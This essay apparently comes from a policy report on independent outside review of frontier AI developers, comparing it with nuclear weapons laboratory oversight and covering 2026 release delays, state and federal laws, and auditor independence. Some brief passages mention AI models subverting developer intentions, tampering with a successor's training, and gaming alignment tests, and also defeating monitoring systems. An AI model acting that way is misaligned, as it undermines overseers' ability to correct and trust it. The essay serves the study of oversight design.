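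The US centre's staff also have weak protection. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Secretary that the centre's new head had been forced out in April after four days and that the next one had resigned in July after three months. In November PBS News carried an Associated Press story that officials at the centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). This brings the testers closer to people who can act on a warning. But the White House also wants American companies to stay ahead of China, and the law that protects the weapons laboratories' directors when they give it unwelcome advice does not cover these testers.

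### The releases that outsiders delayed

In June 2026 the US government twice interfered with a model release. The first case involved Fable 5, which Anthropic had built as a less dangerous version of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and had released that month with safeguards against misuse. The government did not accept that Fable 5 was safer, according to Tom's Hardware. The administration cited security concerns and forced Anthropic to disable the model, Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS. The directive covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

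The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that the June 2 order had given the government no official role in approving releases. Officials instead used a letter imposing export controls. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) also reports that Amazon, which builds its own AI models, had taken concerns about safety problems at Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. The article doesn't establish whether Amazon's complaint led to the directive, but a smaller company with the same evidence would have struggled to reach a cabinet member.

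Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown then went through the models' behaviour under stress with government specialists, line by line. The head of CAISI also held technical meetings with the company. But political officials settled the matter. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

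In the second case, the White House asked OpenAI in late June, before launch, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and started with about 20 customers, although it believed the model did not cross its own risk threshold (Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*). In a memo quoted by Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the arrangement was "not our preferred long-term model". When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely in July, the White House insisted that it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision (Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026).

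So an outside objection can delay a release, even under rules that everyone describes as voluntary. It is much harder to judge whether these two objections were right, because the government has published no test results that would let outsiders compare its case with the companies'. It may have had good classified evidence, or it may have reacted to alarm about Mythos. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to act, but asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (Miami Herald). The weapons laboratories' assessments are also secret, but the laboratories have a process closer to the one Anthropic asked for.

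No public record shows that METR, Britain's institute or any other independent reviewer has delayed or changed a release by objecting to it. Amazon, a rival developer, may be an exception if its complaint prompted the action against Anthropic. METR published a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, but no public account connects that evaluation to the White House's request.

The absence of a clear example in which a developer listened to a critic and fixed the problem suggests that such cases are rare, because developers have strong reason to publicise them. Reviewers may still have had unrecorded effects. A developer might fix a fault quietly before launch, or test more carefully because it knows that METR will read the results, much as the National Academies suspected the weapons designers did.

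In November, Anthropic held back its latest model for six weeks and limited its own staff's use of it, while embedded reviewers were already working there (CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026)). Amodei said "we found" that the filters against misuse were not good enough for more capable models, presenting this as Anthropic's own finding. He did not say whether any of the outside reviewers had raised the problem first.

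## What laws and pledges give outside reviewers

METR and other reviewers work inside Anthropic and OpenAI on terms the companies wrote and can change. A few laws and pledges now set terms from outside, but most give a reviewer less than METR already has.

The newest of these laws and pledges is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement that six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires an outside audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary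 way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, is the most ambitious of these measures and would create a new kind of licensed reviewer.

| | White House accord | California and New York | Illinois | EU code | FRONTIER Act (bill), largest developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the reviewer? | The company hires | No outside review required | The company; pay can't depend on the result | The company appoints | The company, from a list of licensed bodies |
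| What must the reviewer see? | Not specified in published accounts | Nothing | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | Enough of the model to test it properly | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems |
| Who receives the report? | An independent board committee | Nobody | The company; the state gets a redacted copy | The company, and the EU's AI Office where confidentiality terms allow | The Commerce Department and the company, at the same time |
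| Must anyone publish or answer an objection? | The committee should see that the company fixes problems | No | The company publishes a redacted report but need not answer it | The company tells the AI Office whether outsiders influenced its decision | Both |
| Can an objection delay a release? | No such power reported | No | No | Not directly; the European Commission can restrict a model | Only if the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order |
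| Is the reviewer protected? | No protection reported | SB 53 protects certain employees | Certain employees | Good-faith testers of released models | From some lawsuits, but not from being replaced |

### The White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave. An internal team checks those controls, and an outside auditor or evaluator judges whether they work. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

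This last layer gives a specific group of directors the job of following up, whereas Anthropic's own policy doesn't require anyone to answer a reviewer. But nobody can enforce the accord. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors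 to finish. A company could hire one in December and release several more models before the auditor reports.

The auditors will also start a month before the minimum standards are due. This could help if it lets them influence the standards, but the companies have agreed to develop standards and best practices together, so the auditors may end up checking the companies against rules they wrote themselves. Anthropic could probably meet the December deadline by naming one of the evaluators it already works with. The deadline will matter more at Nvidia and SpaceX if they have had no comparable reviewers.

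### Disclosure in two states, an audit in a third

California and New York rely on disclosure, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors and, when it releases a model, to state how far they were involved. A developer that used none can say so and still comply. Disclosure helps readers compare companies but gives reviewers no rights.

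Illinois's SB 315 passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on July 6, 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until January 1, 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls SB 315 the first US law to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers.

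The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor each year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must have experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the law makes the company publish, along with any other material reasonably needed for the audit. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

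The audit covers only whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, which mostly means whether it has published a framework and followed it. An auditor who thinks the framework itself is too weak has no obvious place to say so. By contrast, Livermore's teams assess whether a Los Alamos warhead will work.

An auditor may be able to get around this by examining whether a company's public claims match its private evidence, because the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor might question statements such as Anthropic's public wording in August 2026 about how much AI was speeding up its research. But a company would have a strong defence, because the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

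Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must also describe and justify each redaction, as far as secrecy permits. The British committee chair Liam Byrne asked Anthropic for much the same thing in November and didn't get it. But the developer makes the redactions, and the law entitles state officials who ask for the report only to a redacted version. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general see the auditor's unredacted report on request, according to LegiPlex.

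Only the attorney general can sue under the law, which allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. An adverse audit would probably harm a company more through publicity, or through its effect on customers and insurers, than through the fine.

### The EU code

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of Europe's code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model as part of the risk assessment before its release. Under two large exceptions, a company can skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it also lets companies benefit from the shortage.

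Before release, the company normally sends a report on the model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and whether outside input influenced the decision to release. This comes close to requiring the company to answer its outside evaluators, but the report goes to the regulator, and the evaluators may never see it. The company also sends the evaluators' own reports if their confidentiality agreements allow it.

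The code's best provision for critics applies after a model's release. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators free access to their models, and not to take legal action against them or cut off their access for testing in good faith and publishing what they find. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These commitments bind only the companies that sign the code, which Meta declined to do in 2025.

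### A federal bill that would require an answer

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Congress had passed no similar law by late September, when the White House accord suggested only that it might eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law.

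The middle of the bill's three tiers copies the Illinois audit almost word for word. The top tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which is roughly five companies, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a reviewer licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess it continuously, including models that only the company's staff use.

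Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a disagreement would follow a timetable:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the company and the Commerce Department simultaneously. It has to mention any important limit on what the company let it see.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the verifier in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
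3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company sends the department a summary of the findings that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

No reviewer of a frontier model has had powers comparable to those the bill gives the verifier. The company responds to the verifier's criticism, the verifier gets the final reply, and the government sees the criticism before the company can soften it. Even the critics at the weapons laboratories report first to the director whose work they are criticising. If a company refuses access, the verifier can refer the matter to the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for each day the violation continues. If a federal or participating state law officer thinks a confidentiality redaction goes too far, a Commerce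 Department official can read the original and rule on the redaction within 30 days.

The verifier still couldn't delay a release itself. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would have to give reasons for the suspension and say what would end it. This is much closer to the process Anthropic asked for in June than the export-control letter it received. But the Secretary is a political appointee who could ignore the warning. "Imminent" is also a strict standard, and a model would stay in use while the company and the verifier argued about any risk that didn't meet it.

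The verifier's standard is also hard to apply. The bill treats a company's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would have to weigh the two, as a reviewer with a veto would, and two honest verifiers could reach different verdicts even if they agreed on every test result.

### Why a licence could make silence expensive

The company would still choose its verifier, the arrangement that most encouraged leniency in the experiments on auditors. The bill tries to counter this by requiring the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to carry out. A verifier can therefore reduce its risk of losing its licence by objecting. The department can also order a fresh assessment at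 any time to reproduce a finding, much like the surprise re-checks in Gujarat.

In the earlier made-up example, a reviewing firm kept quiet because objecting would cost it $300,000 in expected future work and bring a benefit worth only $100,000. Suppose the firm also has a licence worth $3 million, because it works for several developers, and a 10% chance of losing it if it hides the problem. Silence would then cost the firm $300,000 on average. Avoiding that loss raises the benefit of objecting to $400,000, which is more than the $300,000 in lost work, so the firm objects.

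This works only if the threat of revocation is credible. If the country has only three or four licensed bodies, revoking one licence could leave a company with nobody to assess it, so officials might hesitate. The bill addresses a possible shortage by having Congress's audit office report every year on how many verifiers there are and how independent they are. Companies also wouldn't have to hire a verifier until a year after the department licenses the first body with room for a client. The licensing rules are due 180 days after the bill becomes law, so the first assessments could easily come two years after it passes.

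### Whether the law protects an outside reviewer

Most whistleblower rules protect employees. The Illinois act forbids developers from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the authorities about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It defines the term as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition doesn't specify the employer, so a METR researcher working inside a developer might try to claim protection. But the surrounding rules, about notices in the developer's workplaces and internal channels for complaints, suggest lawmakers had only the developer's own staff in mind. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also describes the protections as for employees. SB 53 uses a very similar definition.

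New York's general whistleblower law has covered some self-employed contractors since 2022, so it could protect an expert hired directly by a developer, but probably not a reviewing firm's staff. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced in May 2025, would also protect independent contractors.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive is considerably better for outsiders. It covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and it counts the early cancellation of a contract as retaliation. It can also protect the firm that the whistleblower works for. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, so a reviewer in Europe who reports such a breach has a legal defence if the developer cancels the contract in response.

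All these rules were written for people who report wrongdoing or a serious danger, but a reviewer's dissent is usually milder. For example, METR told Anthropic that a survey of 16 people was poor evidence, which is a professional opinion about a lawful report. If Anthropic had responded by not inviting METR back, none of the whistleblower laws would clearly have applied. The law for the weapons laboratories protects directors' professional views whether or not anyone has broken a rule, but the American AI laws have no equivalent for reviewers.

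The FRONTIER Act would protect its verifiers from lawsuits. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious injury, and would have to show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This might persuade cautious firms to enter the field, but it would also remove one of the usual reasons reviewers have to be careful. The section on verifiers doesn't limit a company's freedom to switch verifiers after a bad report.

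### Proposals for an auditing profession

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper by several dozen researchers, presents the fullest design. It calls for auditors to examine whole companies, including internal use of models, security and how executives make safety decisions. It also proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to tell readers how much they can trust an audit.

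At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. Level 1 corresponds to best practice as of January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and examines company-wide risks. Level 4 would rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

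Labels like these would have made METR's 2025 and 2026 reviews easier to interpret, because a newspaper reader would see "METR agrees" in both cases. When METR agreed in 2025 that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, it relied largely on a report Anthropic had written. Its 2026 review, which included eleven weeks inside the company, was probably closer to level 2.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. This deals with auditors who hope for a job at a company they audit, but it also shrinks the already small pool of qualified auditors, since many of the people who understand frontier models have recently worked for a developer.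 Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Limiting how much of an auditor's income can come from one client would be simpler, but hard to apply when there are only about five large clients.

The auditors would answer to an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the board that has overseen US accounting firms since the Enron scandal. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The FRONTIER Act gives a similar job to a Commerce Department official. A separate nonprofit would be less exposed to the kind of political pressure that has unsettled the department's AI testing centre, but it would need secure funding.

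The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test models, has taken a more modest approach. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and openness in outside evaluations. Developers can ignore it, but a small nonprofit negotiating alone with a huge company can at least point to terms that its peers also expect. If most good evaluators refused to work on worse terms, developers would face some pressure to meet the standard even without a law.

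Many of the people promoting these ideas would benefit from them. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could expect more work. They also know better than anyone what current contracts leave out.

### Cost, delay, secrecy and capture

The audit requirement was still contentious among some industry groups when the Illinois bill passed, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. The direct cost looks small for companies this size. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. At an assumed $500,000 per person-year, that is about $265,000, or 0.05% of the revenue of the smallest company Illinois covers. A full audit would cover many more questions and take up a lot of the developer's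 own staff time, but even twenty times that amount would be about 1% of revenue. The scarcity of qualified auditors is a better objection than cost. If the law requires more audits than good auditors can carry out, companies will hire bad ones, and Brundage and colleagues themselves worry about audits becoming a "checkbox exercise".

The objection that review would delay releases is weaker, at least against the American texts, because none of them makes a release wait for a private reviewer, and even the government's testing period of up to 30 days is voluntary. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight starts too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. A verifier who arrives months after a release has to reconstruct why executives approved it,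 partly from the memories of people with an interest in defending the decision. Requiring companies to write down the reasons and objections on the day they decide would take almost no extra work.

Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit can go out of date within days or weeks. They suggest that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse when those assumptions stop being true. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes quickly, and auditors would return after a major release or a serious incident. This avoids delaying every launch, but it relies on someone noticing promptly that an assumption has failed.

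On secrecy, the paper argues that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers under strict terms. This is convincing for access but less so for publication, where the interests of the company and the public really do conflict. Restrictions on taking notes could be a particular problem for a dissenter, who may have to defend a finding months later against people who still have all the documents. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could impose only "narrowly tailored" security measures on its licensed verifier, but it could restrict note-taking in the bill's annual compliance audit, just as it can in Illinois. The "narrowly tailored" limit should probably apply to those audits too.

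The proposals are weakest against capture, in which reviewers come to serve the companies they are meant to check. Licensing and disclosure would make it harder for a developer to hire an obviously friendly firm. But each verifier would propose its own tests and methods when applying for a licence, so a developer could still choose the approved verifier with the easiest ones. Random assignment from the licensed pool would prevent this. None of the laws or bills requires it, even though it was central to the reform in Gujarat and would need only a small change to the FRONTIER Act.

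## Which laboratory features would work at AI developers

Access and reporting lines are the weapons laboratories' most useful features for AI developers, though both would need changes. Protection for dissent would need to be rebuilt almost from scratch. Rotation had little effect at the laboratories, and AI has too few qualified reviewers to rotate them freely.

AI developers have much more financial reason than Los Alamos to influence their critics, so rules borrowed from the laboratories can't depend on the same goodwill. A Los Alamos director who reports a fault in a warhead doesn't lose a sale, and may even get funds for the repair. An AI developer makes money by releasing models. If a new model would bring in $10 million a day, a 30-day delay would postpone $300 million of income, and a competitor might launch first.

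### Access without an equal peer

Livermore's teams have the data, computer codes and experience to redo a Los Alamos calculation, but few outside reviewers of AI could redo a developer's work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an example from the launch of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to find out what a malicious user could achieve. It asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it, because organisations other than the major AI companies rarely have the necessary infrastructure.

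Reviewers would design the experiments, and the developer would have to supply the computing power and other tools they lack, and sometimes run the tests. Reviewers would therefore need to be able to request things the developer hadn't offered. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a useful rule for such requests. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks with a handful of OpenAI's models and can request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

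Red-team members at the weapons laboratories could talk to employees without telling management first, but outside assessors have less access to employees at OpenAI. The evaluation company Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these arrangements and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. But an employee with doubts about a model will probably say less if the company knows about the conversation.

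Developers worry that reviewers will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that one proposed safeguard was to have company staff watch the reviewers work. This could spoil the review, because staff who see how a reviewer builds a test can train the next model to pass it, perhaps without meaning to cheat. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy as much as developers do, and that current methods protect evaluators less well. A better safeguard would be to control what information leaves the building. Reviewers could use company computers, and only one or two of them would read the most sensitive files.

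Reviewers will still have to decide how to treat missing evidence. Buck points out in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that if reviewers make their best guess, a developer with bad results does better by hiding them. If they assume the worst, people with inside knowledge may stop taking them seriously. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies, initially gave Google a poor score for security because it had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff then found the ratings less credible. Reviewers could avoid this dilemma by publishing their best estimate with a list of the claims they couldn't check. The developer's board could then treat those claims as unproved.

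### Rival developers as reviewers

OpenAI's competitors are best equipped to check its work. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* suggests that the two companies see some value in checking each other's work.

But Los Alamos and Livermore can show each other everything because the same government pays for both and owns the weapons. Anthropic could use what it learned at OpenAI in its own products, and would profit if its objections delayed an OpenAI launch. Cotra writes that sharing detailed information privately with competitors is very tough "socially and legally", and that companies' attempts to share evidence privately have proved very difficult. Antitrust law probably adds to the problem because it generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. If OpenAI advised Anthropic to postpone a model and Anthropic gave OpenAI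 the same advice a month later, regulators might suspect such an agreement even if both warnings were sincere.

Competitors could instead lend their tests. For example, OpenAI would write attacks, and a neutral body such as METR or a government institute would run them on Anthropic's model. OpenAI would never see the model and would have no say in its release. The neutral body would run the same attacks on OpenAI's models too, so OpenAI would gain little from writing an unfair test. This would bring in a competitor's technical skill but not its judgement of how Anthropic trained the model, and that judgement is closer to what Livermore's teams provide.

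### Publishing evidence or giving a verdict

Livermore's teams use simulations to check a warhead's performance against written military requirements. They may disagree with Los Alamos about whether the warhead will meet those requirements, but both laboratories know what would count as failure. Nobody has agreed on equivalent requirements for AI.

One substitute is the developer's own claims, which Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that reviewers verify or falsify. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI covers four claims, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). One is that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, and another is that reviewers could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. Both are specific enough to investigate. But a developer that writes its own claims can leave out an awkward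 one, much as a laboratory director can when choosing an independent team's questions.

Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about verification. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught a model to do well on those tests. Reviewers should therefore first produce evidence, by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding creative ways to test them. They should publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions without trusting the reviewers' judgement.

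She gives three reasons. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, which rarely give enough detail for anyone to copy the methods. Scientists outside the companies would bring fresh ideas, and they have less to gain from fast progress. Publication also lets people judge the reviewers, which makes it harder for a developer to get away with hiring friendly ones. If a reviewer publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether the investigation was any good.

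The argument for confidential verdicts is that some evidence can't safely be made public. Details of how to defeat a monitoring system would help attackers, and Anthropic cited a similar concern about helping competitors when it redacted METR's November review. Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency is not enough, because many details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. They would give the full report to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and publish a summary or a redacted copy.

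Buck calls this second approach "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. The reviewer turns private facts into a public conclusion, so readers have to trust the reviewer's reasoning as well as its honesty.

Cotra's argument is stronger for the science of AI risk in general, where a wrong verdict could mislead everyone for years. A release decision has a deadline, so a board can't wait for other scientists to argue over the data. Reviewers should give the board a verdict and publish the evidence behind it wherever they can. OpenAI's terms bar Transluce from publishing results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, and outside scientists have no other way to study those models.

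### Who receives the objection

A laboratory director's letter goes to the President and Congress, who didn't design the warhead and who answer to voters. A company's board is above the executives who wrote the risk assessment, but it also wants the company to succeed, and it may have appointed the chief executive whose judgement the reviewer is disputing.

Even so, OpenAI's new arrangement improves on the laboratories' in one respect. The law guarantees the President only the director's summary of the critics' findings, whereas Transluce's complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and others asked for this kind of unfiltered contact with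 boards.

Anthropic could make a similar promise about its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic keeps a right to review and approve reports by firms it hasn't worked with before, while those firms learn how its models work. There may be good reasons to check what such a firm tells the public, but they don't apply to what it tells the board.

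Directors could still read an objection and do nothing, but that would be harder if it also went to someone outside the company. The National Academies found that some Sandia review panels are made up entirely of outsiders and report both to a committee of Sandia's board and to the NNSA. An AI developer could name a government testing body as the second recipient without waiting for Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act. Given the political pressure on the US testing centre, the government shouldn't be the only recipient either.

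### A yearly cycle and frequent releases

Splitting the work makes more sense than squeezing the 14-month weapons assessment into the few months between AI models, which would rush every part of the review. A standing team would study things that change slowly, such as monitoring, security and how executives make decisions, and a short review before each release would cover only what was new. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

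Small updates don't need the full process. Sandia matches the rigour of its internal reviews and its choice of reviewers to the complexity and risk of the work. A developer could do the same, provided the standing team could challenge its decision to call an update minor.

The short review should also happen before employees start using a model for ordinary work. Once they do, a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns.

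Thirty days could be enough for a standing team, which would already know how the company works. Transluce has six weeks for a fairly narrow question, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, but much of that time goes on learning how the company works. A new team would also have to learn this, so it should examine only one or two claims in depth.

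### Protecting a reviewer who can lose access

Los Alamos can't dismiss a critic from Livermore, because Livermore is a separate employer with its own budget and the law protects its director. Someone reviewing an AI model may also have an independent employer, but the developer can still decide not to invite that employer back.

Contracts could fix part of this. The developer would appoint its standing reviewer for a set period, say three years, and could end the appointment early only for a security breach or serious misconduct. Someone outside the company would decide whether either had occurred. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter also asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

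Neither would remove the hope of future rewards. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's AEF-1 standard for evaluations can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing a reviewer. He also criticises the standard's employment check for missing recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his example, a reviewer gets an offer from the company under review that would quadruple his salary, and worries that a critical report would end his chances.

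An outside assessor that might one day sell itself to a developer has far more money at stake than an employee's salary or next year's contract. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire apparently turned OpenAI down.

A waiting period before reviewers can work for a company they have reviewed would help. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, an essay proposing outside review of companies' risk reports, tentatively suggests that reviewers promise to take no pay from any AI company for five years. That would put off many of the people best able to do the work. A one-year wait, together with a ban on job or takeover talks during a review, would deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest. It would also help to include at least one reviewer that could lose its access without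 much harm. Buck says that Redwood Research is mostly in this position, because it doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers.

### Rotation with a small pool

The two design laboratories relied on being permanent institutions with different methods rather than on rotating staff. An AI developer that replaced its whole review team every few years would lose much of its knowledge, and the studies of factory inspectors suggest that inexperience can do more harm than familiarity.

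A developer could instead keep its standing team, replace a few members each year, and add a second team for each major release. An outside body would choose the second team by lot from a pool of approved reviewers, so that the developer couldn't pick a lenient one. *Focus transparency on risk reports* suggests that groups entering such a pool should have to show that they have no financial conflicts and can keep secrets. They would also have to prove they were serious, for example by paying a large deposit or getting a government to appoint them. A deposit would favour rich groups. The lottery would also need a test of technical skill.

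The pool of reviewers could be small. Suppose five developers each make six major releases a year, and a team of four spends a month on each release. This adds up to 120 person-months a year, or ten full-time reviewers. In practice the pool would need more, because releases sometimes coincide.

Secrecy rules could greatly increase the number of reviewers needed. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring reviewers from working at two developers at once, which would matter little for reviewers who spend only a month at each. But if reviewers also had to wait six months before moving to another developer, each could do fewer than two reviews a year, and the pool would need about 70 people. Developers that want both long waiting periods and experienced reviewers will have to help pay to train many more.

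### A veto or a required answer

People who want reviewers to have a veto usually start from the burden of proof. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that a research programme should be interrupted if experts reasonably disagree about whether it is about to cause human extinction. According to the essay, evaluators reverse the burden of proof by letting companies continue until someone proves a particular system dangerous. The default matters a great deal when evidence is scarce, because a company can avoid looking for evidence of danger.

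Suppose that 10 of 200 proposed releases are too dangerous and the other 190 are safe enough. An independent reviewer objects to 8 of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, to 19 of the safe ones. With a veto, the reviewer stops all 27. If the company only has to answer objections, say it holds back 4 of the dangerous releases and 4 of the safe ones. The veto then stops 4 more dangerous releases but also blocks 15 more safe ones. That is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about four times as much harm as blocking a safe one, and a catastrophe would do far more harm than that.

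But the veto also gives the company a stronger reason to find a lenient reviewer. If it finds one who objects to only 2 of the 10 dangerous models, the veto stops 2, while an independent reviewer who could only demand an answer would have stopped 4. So a veto is worth having only if someone other than the developer chooses the reviewer, and today OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own.

For now, letting reviewers record an objection that the company must answer before release seems better than giving them a veto, and it can still put the burden of proof on the developer. If the company can't answer an objection, the board has to state that it is approving the release even though a claim is unproved. A regulator or an independent board committee could hold the veto, because either can weigh a model's benefits as well as its danger.

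OpenAI has already answered reviewers in roughly this way. After the outside review of gpt-oss, it recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others, and the reviewers' comments changed how it ran the tests. The recommendations concerned its methods, not whether to release the model, so rejecting one was less awkward than overruling a warning against release.

### Illustration: a 30-day review with one disagreement

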